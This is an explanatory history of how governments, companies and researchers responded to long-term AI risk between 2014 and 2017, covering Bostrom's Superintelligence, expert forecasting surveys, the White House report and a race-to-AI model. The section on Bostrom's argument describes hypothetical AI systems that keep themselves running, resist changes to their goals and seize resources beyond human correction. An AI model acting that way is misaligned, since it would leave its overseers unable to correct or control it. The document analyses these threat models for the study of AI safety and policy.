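# How governments and companies responded to long-term AI risk in the mid-2010s

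## Why superintelligence became a policy question between 2014 and 2016

Long-term AI risk is the harm that people expect from future artificial intelligence far more capable than the systems of 2016, above all a loss of human control over it. In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good described how a machine cleverer than its makers could design an even cleverer one. For decades afterwards, mostly philosophers, novelists and a few small institutes discussed the subject. Between 2014 and early 2017, governments and companies took it up. The White House held a public inquiry into AI, parliamentarians in Britain and Europe wrote reports on it, and the companies with the most advanced systems began to promise oversight of their own work.

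### The terms

American officials took their definitions of narrow and general AI from the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that concluded the White House inquiry. Narrow AI addresses one specific application, such as playing a strategy game, translating text or recognising images. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Nobody had built such a system in 2016, and the Council saw a "broad chasm" between it and narrow AI.

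Superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The range of domains matters as much as the level of performance. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it was narrow AI because it could only play chess. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want, even where their instructions are incomplete.

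### What AI could do at the time

In the older "expert system" approach, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into software. In machine learning, an engineer instead chooses a mathematical model with adjustable parameters, often millions of them, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model does well on a set of examples. The engineer then tests the model on new examples. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large networks of simple units, each of which combines several input values into one output and passes it on.

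*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, dates the breakthrough to 2012. That year, Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto used graphics chips designed for video games to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network that far outperformed its competitors. The National Science and Technology Council reported that the best error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human error rate of about 5 percent. The Council also reported weaknesses. Researchers could construct images that look like random noise to a person but that a trained model labels, with high confidence, as a particular object. Engineers also usually could not extract a simple explanation of why a trained model worked.

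The other milestone of the period was AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Go has too many possible positions, which are too hard to evaluate, for a computer to win by searching through them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses deep "policy networks" to select promising moves and deep "value networks" to estimate how good a position is. A search procedure combines the two with simulated continuations of the game. The program learned by studying human experts' games and then playing millions of games against itself (Science News, *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go*). Silver (2016) reported that it won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to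 nil.

Lee Sedol of South Korea was a much stronger opponent. Hassabis (2016) followed the match in Seoul game by game, from 9 to 15 March 2016, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee won the fourth with a move that commentators called brilliant, which AlphaGo answered with a mistake. He resigned the fifth after 280 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote that the milestone had come "a decade earlier than many predicted". He was describing his own company's success, but the White House report also noted that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised experts. The match is decent evidence that AI was advancing quickly, but poor evidence that it was becoming more general. AlphaGo was strictly narrow AI, and the Council thought it infeasible to extend any one narrow solution into a general one.

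### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. He argued that machines can reach human-level intelligence, that they could then improve quickly, that their goals need not match ours, and that people might get no chance to correct a mistake. Brundage reviewed the book at length in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal *Futures*, and set out its reasoning and the objections to it.

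Bostrom considered several routes to greater-than-human intelligence, including software copies of human brains, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces, and judged AI the most plausible. Drawing on expert opinion, he claimed only a "fairly sizeable chance" of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. He saw no reason for progress to stop at that level, because software has advantages over brains: people can copy it, edit it and give it more memory. He borrowed a comparison from the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence.

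To analyse how fast a machine might cross that second distance, Bostrom treated the growth of intelligence as a fraction. The rate of improvement equals "optimization power", the effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it:

dI/dt = O / R

While human engineers supply the effort, optimization power (O) grows at the pace of an ordinary research programme. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so O rises with the system's intelligence (I). If O is proportional to I and recalcitrance (R), the difficulty of making further improvements, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If R falls, the doublings come closer together, producing an intelligence explosion. But if R rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate, and if R rises faster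 than that, growth slows. The equation alone can't determine which of these would happen.

The claim about goals rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A mind as able as Einstein's could, without contradiction, want only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones. Whatever its final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes smarter and acquires resources. A superintelligence could therefore be dangerous without hating anyone, because its goal leaves out something people care about. For example, Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" that responds by burying everyone in concrete coffins on heroin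 drips.

Engineers normally deal with incomplete instructions by watching a system fail and fixing it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that this would work for a superintelligent system. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist any change to that goal, and if one project pulled far enough ahead of all others, its system could pursue that goal on a global scale. Bostrom wrote that humans have one advantage: "we get to make the first move". He examined the safeguards that most people think of first, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and found most of them surprisingly dangerous.

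The last part of the argument depends heavily on speed. If improvement is slow and many projects advance together, people have time to notice errors, and no single system can advance too fast to be corrected. Critics therefore focused on whether an intelligence explosion would happen. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so "there's no one place to improve it", and one project could hardly outpace everyone else's combined efforts. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading of the book, looked for evidence that more effort speeds up a technology and found surprisingly little, which casts doubt on the role of O in the fraction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, suspected that R would rise steeply because AI might face exponentially growing complexity, perhaps the same obstacle that human intelligence faces.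 Brundage concluded that Bostrom had not settled the matter but had shown an explosion to be possible enough to deserve research. That is about as much as the argument can support, and it provides no estimate of how likely an explosion is.

Pueyo (2018) raised a different objection in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He observed that most research on superintelligence is about aligning a machine's goals with its programmer's and leaves out the surrounding economy. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved that technical problem, but the machines run firms in an almost unregulated market. Competition then favours the firms that grow fastest, whatever the programmers intended, and the results could be very bad for people and the environment. The scenario is deliberately extreme, but it shows why politicians would still have decisions to make even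 if an alignment method succeeded.

Bostrom offered little policy advice. He proposed that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and that anyone who develops superintelligence do so for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found both principles hard to disagree with but short on detail, because Bostrom gave few hints about which technologies to slow or how to get rival companies to cooperate.

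### The public warnings

The best-known warnings began before the book was published. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the release of a Hollywood film about AI, they warned against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They also separated two problems that later debate often confused. The short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, they wrote, and the long-term effect depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

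Elon Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on 24 October 2014. Answering an audience question, he guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). More importantly for policy, he said he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level" (CSER, *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*). His next line, the most colourful, gave Kedmey (2014) the headline *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

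Hawking returned to the subject in a television interview on 2 December 2014. Asked about the new software that helped him speak, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", as quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. The article also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less alarmed. He expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time" but admitted that nobody could know what a machine cleverer than us would do.

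Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also voiced concern about superintelligence in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become a concern a few decades later. He did not understand "why some people are not concerned". One of those people was Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory and had said of a loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen", according to the BBC's *Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat*. Gates did not want to halt AI development. A week before the Reddit session, he had told an interviewer that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down", as quoted in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015).

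When Reddit users asked Gates about regulation in March 2016, he answered that he had not seen "any concrete proposal on how you would do the regulation" (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). This time he described the danger as a few people controlling a platform with extreme intelligence. Hawking had warned of machines that no human controls, and the two dangers call for different laws.

Four non-profit groups stood behind much of this. Hawking and his co-authors named them as almost the only places doing serious research on the problem:

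- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, under Bostrom's direction, studied threats to humanity's long-term future.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge studied dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, AI among them.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems safe.
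- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, which Tegmark co-founded in 2014, brought researchers and donors together and circulated an open letter on AI research in January 2015.

The people giving these warnings were closely connected. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it announced their article, so three of the four authors were recommending a centre that they advised. Gates said he agreed with Musk, and The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traced Musk's concerns to Bostrom. The warnings are therefore better read as one argument gaining famous supporters than as several people reaching the same conclusion independently. Their fame got the argument into the newspapers but did not make its reasoning stronger.

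### Why the question fell to both governments and companies

For most of the field's history, the US government had been the main funder of basic AI research in the country, through agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation. By 2016, industry was rapidly increasing its own investment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that his company was rethinking everything it did around machine learning, and the head of IBM spoke of betting the company on AI. The shift also showed in the period's two technical markers, as AlexNet came from a university in 2012 and AlphaGo from a Google subsidiary four years later. OpenAI, which Musk and the investor Sam Altman founded in 2015 as a non-profit to build general AI, was also private. With this work moving into private organizations, officials had to ask the developers what the next systems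 would do.

Governments still had large research budgets and the power to regulate. In 2015 the British government helped set up the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for data science and AI. American regulators already supervised cars and aircraft, and could adapt their existing rules to self-driving cars and drones. But such rules govern products, and a superintelligence might do damage before anyone offered it for sale.

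Neither companies nor governments could deal with the problem alone. A laboratory could tighten its own procedures but not those of its competitors, and a company that slowed down for safety risked losing to one that did not. A government could regulate only the companies on its own territory, which is presumably why Musk also spoke of international oversight. According to Ritchie and colleagues, people concerned with AI safety were thinking about severe harm from future systems, while lawmakers and regulators concentrated on unfair results from existing ones.

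### Timeline, January 2014 to February 2017

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| 1 May 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their warning in The Independent |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk calls for regulatory oversight of AI at MIT |
| 2 December 2014 | The BBC broadcasts Hawking's warning |
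| January 2015 | FLI circulates its open letter; Gates states his concern on Reddit (28 January) |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others announce OpenAI |
| 28 January 2016 | The journal Nature publishes the AlphaGo paper |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| May 2016 | The White House charters a subcommittee on machine learning and AI |
| June 2016 | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asks the public for comments on AI |
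| 6 September 2016 | OSTP publishes the comments, from 161 responses |
| September 2016 | Large technology companies announce the Partnership on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House report appears (12 October); a House of Commons committee reports on robotics and AI |
| February 2017 | The European Parliament asks the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics |

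## How far off experts thought general AI was

A government's response to Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* depended on when machines might match people, though the argument itself did not. Officials would need laws and emergency plans if that might happen within a few years, but they could fund some research and monitor progress if it was several decades away. The White House inquiry of 2016 took the second view, basing its timeline on the opinions of AI researchers, which several groups had tried to collect.

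### The survey that gave even odds by 2040

The White House report printed numbers from only one survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, they sent a questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. They received 170 responses to 549 invitations, a response rate of 31 percent.

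Müller and Bostrom thought that the phrase "human-level intelligence" would put some researchers off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most human professions no worse than an ordinary person does. Respondents assumed that science would continue without major disruption. They then named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that HLMI would exist, choosing any year up to 5000 or ticking "never". The medians were:

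| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General AI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Three of the four groups put the date for even odds of general AI at 2048 or later. The overall figure of 2040 matches that of the general AI conferences, whose participants gave 72 of the 170 responses. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who ran his own survey, argued in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 most cited authors were leading experts, and that researchers who work on general AI might be predisposed to expect it early.

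The estimates also varied widely. The average year given for a 50 percent chance of general AI was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents chose dates centuries away. Another 28 respondents ticked "never" for a 90 percent chance.

Sceptics may have declined to take part in the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that talk of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the field's failures. To test whether sceptics were under-represented, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and their answers did not lean towards later dates, but three responses are too few to rule out a bias.

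Müller and Bostrom also asked what would happen once HLMI existed. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within 30 years. The most cited authors put those chances at 5 and 50 percent. On average, respondents saw a 31 percent chance that the long-run outcome for humanity would be bad or extremely bad. The general AI group, which was the most committed to building such a system, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 percent, compared with 8 percent among the most cited authors.

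An older poll shows how much the results depend on who answers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 answered "more than 50 years" and 50 answered "never". Müller and Bostrom wrote that they intended their own survey to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

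### How wording moved the date by decades

Katja Grace, who had questioned Bostrom's account of speed, helped run a larger survey from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting seven weeks after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol. She and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

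Their definition of HLMI was harder to meet. It required that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three points, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's points and averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

On average, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by about 2061.

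Half of the respondents named a year for a fixed probability, and the other half named a probability for a fixed number of years. Some answered about "every task", and others first considered particular jobs and then every occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from the group where Grace and Salvatier worked, gives the plain medians:

| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
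|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 40 years |
| Chance that machines can do every task in 40 years | 30% |
| Chance that machines can do every task in 20 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 90 years |
| Chance that machines can do every occupation in 20 years | 0.01% |

If people answered consistently, the first two rows would agree, and the second would show 50 percent. The answers about tasks and occupations are even less consistent. A machine that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation of jobs cannot come later than HLMI. But respondents placed it 50 years later, and the probabilities they gave for the two happening within 20 years differ by a factor of a thousand. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on whether asking about fixed years or fixed probabilities gives more accurate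 forecasts, so they averaged the two.

Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with North American degrees in 74. Seniority and citation counts, which might indicate expertise, did not predict the answers. This is some reason to doubt that respondents were drawing on specialised knowledge of when HLMI would arrive.

When researchers were asked the same form of question that Müller and Bostrom had used, the median date for even odds moved from 2040 to 2057. Three years of rapid progress had apparently made researchers more cautious, but the stricter definition probably explains part of the shift. Grace and colleagues reported that Walsh used the older, easier definition and still got late dates, 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists, so the makeup of Müller and Bostrom's sample probably mattered too.

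Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Stuart Russell's summary of the danger from a highly capable system with slightly wrong goals. Seventy percent considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. On AI Impacts' page, Grace interpreted these results as broadly supporting the case for AI safety. They also suggest that many researchers thought the problem was real but not urgent.

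### The dispute over Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that newspapers were exaggerating the danger. In March 2016 the main American AI association, AAAI, sent a single question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title for researchers with long records of achievement. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* lists the replies from the 80 fellows who answered, 41 percent of the total:

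- In the next 10 years: 0 percent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- Never: 25 percent

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, and the headline was that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who also worked on Grace's survey, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the most cited authors who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

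Dafoe and Russell also objected to how Etzioni interpreted the third answer, that superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and counted everyone who chose this answer as unworried. Russell had chosen it himself. The answer covers both people who expect superintelligence in 2045 and people who expect it in 3000, and it doesn't show whether they think it is dangerous. Dafoe and Russell added that most people do not ignore climate change even though its worst effects are more than 25 years away.

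They also argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even odds of human-level ability, so most people would expect superintelligence later still. They were right about this, and by their count Etzioni's headline could have reported that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. His data do support a narrower claim against any newspaper that called superintelligence imminent, since only six of 80 accomplished researchers expected it within 25 years.

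Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that he still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell on many details and that "time will tell".

### Stanford's panel and overpopulation on Mars

Etzioni also sat on the first study panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project launched in December 2014 to assess the field periodically for a century. The panel's 17 members published their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), in September 2016. It covered eight areas of city life, including transport, health care and employment. According to slides from AI100 (2016), the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

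The word "imminent" matters in that judgement because the panel was looking ahead to 2030, and most of the surveys' respondents would have agreed with it about that period. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the panel had concentrated on specialised technologies already spreading through daily life because general intelligence was "much further from realization". The panel's choice of subject therefore depended on a forecast. An essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, accused the panel of claiming that superhuman AI could not be achieved at all.

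Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the sceptics' best-known comparison. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he wrote that worrying about evil superintelligence today was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody had landed there. He repeated the comparison in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the day of AlphaGo's first game against Lee. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

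A longer version in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* makes Ng's reasoning clearer. He thought that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. His timeline was much longer than those in the surveys, where even the late median estimates for full automation fell within about a century. His doubt about early work was harder to dismiss, since most of Grace's respondents also thought that working on Russell's problem was less valuable than working on other problems.

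The comparison also assumes that the trouble would build up slowly, as crowding on Mars would, giving people time to notice and respond. Bostrom's concern was that a system might improve too quickly for anyone to correct it, in which case people would need to do the work beforehand. Dafoe and Russell drew a comparison with September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. This shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but it is only one case, and they picked it because Rutherford was wrong.

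### What the White House made of the forecasts

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", which it described as the consensus of private-sector experts. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence within 20 years.

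Later in the same report, the Council cited Müller and Bostrom's finding that half of respondents saw at least even odds by 2040. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though they do not strictly contradict each other, since 2040 is more than two decades after 2016. A straight line between Müller and Bostrom's medians, 10 percent by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040, gives roughly 40 percent by 2036, which few people would call very unlikely. The Council also said the survey was about "human-level General AI", which by the Council's own definition covers the full range of cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom had asked about most professions, an easier standard.

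The Council gave its reasons for discounting the survey in footnotes. Expert estimates ran from 2030 to centuries away. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took 40. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made. Another review found that technology forecasts more than ten years out were rarely more accurate than a coin flip. The Council did not apply this last finding to its own prediction, although it undermines confident predictions of a late arrival as much as those of an early one.

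Grace's survey would have been a better source for Holdren and Smith, but her paper did not appear until 2017. When asked directly, the median respondent gave machines a 10 percent chance of doing every task within 20 years.

### The plan to see it coming

The Council expected decades of notice, so it concluded that superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. It recommended three ways for the government to watch for general AI instead. The subcommittee on machine learning and AI should monitor progress, report regularly to senior officials and keep a list of milestones up to date. The government should follow AI in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed, including about milestones they were likely to reach soon.

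President Barack Obama described the same plan in an interview with *Wired*, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. He said general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks that would indicate some general intelligence" on the horizon. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out".

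The plan had two weaknesses. The Council named no action for the government to take once a system reached a milestone, so even a perfect warning would have led only to a report. The recommendation to companies was also voluntary. Commercial laboratories still published their findings regularly in 2016, but the Council warned that competition might make them more secretive and their progress harder to follow.

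AI researchers at the White House's workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone. By late 2026, AI systems had gone a long way towards all of them:

- Some researchers expected narrow systems to take on broader and less structured tasks. Their example was a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. Progress has been clearest in software. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic. It completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. These results cannot tell anyone whether a robot could clean the house.
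- Others looked for a single method that could replace several separate ones. This has largely happened. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and other data, now translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, all of which once needed different techniques.
- A third group pointed to transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The Council imagined a model that learned English-to-Spanish translation and could then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French, or write Russian poetry. Language models can do all of this. A harder test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), gave that model 62.7 percent under its standard conditions. The best score in March had been below 1 percent.

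The foundation did not claim that GPT-6 Astra was general AI. The milestones were reasonable signs of progress, but an observer could not tell from them how far off general AI still was.

### Which forecasts can be judged in 2026

Expert opinion about when general AI will arrive has changed surprisingly little. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date that Grace's respondents gave.

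The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that general AI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, said 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. The survey also set a demanding standard, requiring a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute suspects that its experts are too cautious, because recent test results have exceeded their expectations.

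Most of the old forecasts of general AI cannot be judged yet. The even-odds dates of 2040, 2050 and 2061 have not arrived, and Holdren and Smith's 20 years have not ended. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2022. It did not appear by then, but they had given that outcome a 90 percent chance. The fellows Etzioni surveyed were clearly right on one point, since none of them expected superintelligence within ten years.

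The forecasts about narrow tasks are easier to check. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 tasks, and respondents gave 20 of them at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2026 AI could write a high-school history essay good enough for high marks, and language models could do this several years before then.

The forecast for mathematics was off by much more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within about 43 years, or by around 2059, a machine would routinely prove theorems fit for the top journals and also choose which theorems to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but the company warned that the others might contain errors. Nobody can say that the model fully meets the standard until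 mathematicians have reviewed the manuscripts, but the 2059 forecast now looks decades too late.

AI researcher is the job whose automation matters most for an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts reported that in 2016, experts' median estimate of the chance of automating it within ten years was zero. That forecast has narrowly held. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study.

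## Proposals for cooperation, regulation and liability

The White House planned to watch for general AI and left later officials to decide what to do about it. Some researchers and company founders wanted to act sooner. They proposed agreements between developers, limits on what laboratories publish, a regulator to inspect AI companies, and new rules on who pays when AI causes harm. Many of these proposals addressed the race dynamic, the pressure on competing developers to neglect safety in order to finish first.

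### The race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this race dynamic into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first true AI, which the three FHI researchers assumed would be extremely powerful. The model has four main variables:

- Capability (c) is a team's ability to build AI. Each team draws its capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ.
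- Safety level (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. Each team chooses its own.
- Enmity (e) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.
- Information is what the teams know about capabilities. They may know nothing, only their own capability, or everyone's.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

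Suppose Team A has a capability of 1.2 and Team B has 1.0. Both choose a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. Team A scores 0.3 and Team B scores 0.1, so A wins, with a 10 percent risk of disaster. Team B's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If B lowers its safety level to 0.6, it scores 0.4 and wins. This raises the risk of disaster to 40 percent, but it also raises B's expected payoff to 0.6, so the less capable team has an incentive to cut safety.

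Team A's payoff has meanwhile fallen from 0.9 to 0.3. It can retake the lead by going just below 0.8, and then B can cut again. Armstrong and colleagues calculated where this process stops. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team ends up at

s = Δ / e

where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. In the example, that is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Team B could still win by going just below 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because letting A win is also worth 0.2 to it. Team A therefore wins after all, with a 60 percent risk of disaster, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at 0.9. B's lead was only a step on the way. At equilibrium the most capable team always wins, and competition makes its AI more dangerous.

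The calculation is different when nobody knows any team's capability. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

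s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ set at 2, the model's formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

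In this table, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, as expected. Less obviously, it also rises with knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

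Extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to come first among many. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended that teams merge, that nations and groups build trust, and that researchers favour approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Secrecy about capabilities could also lower the risk in many cases, but they admitted it would make trust harder to build.

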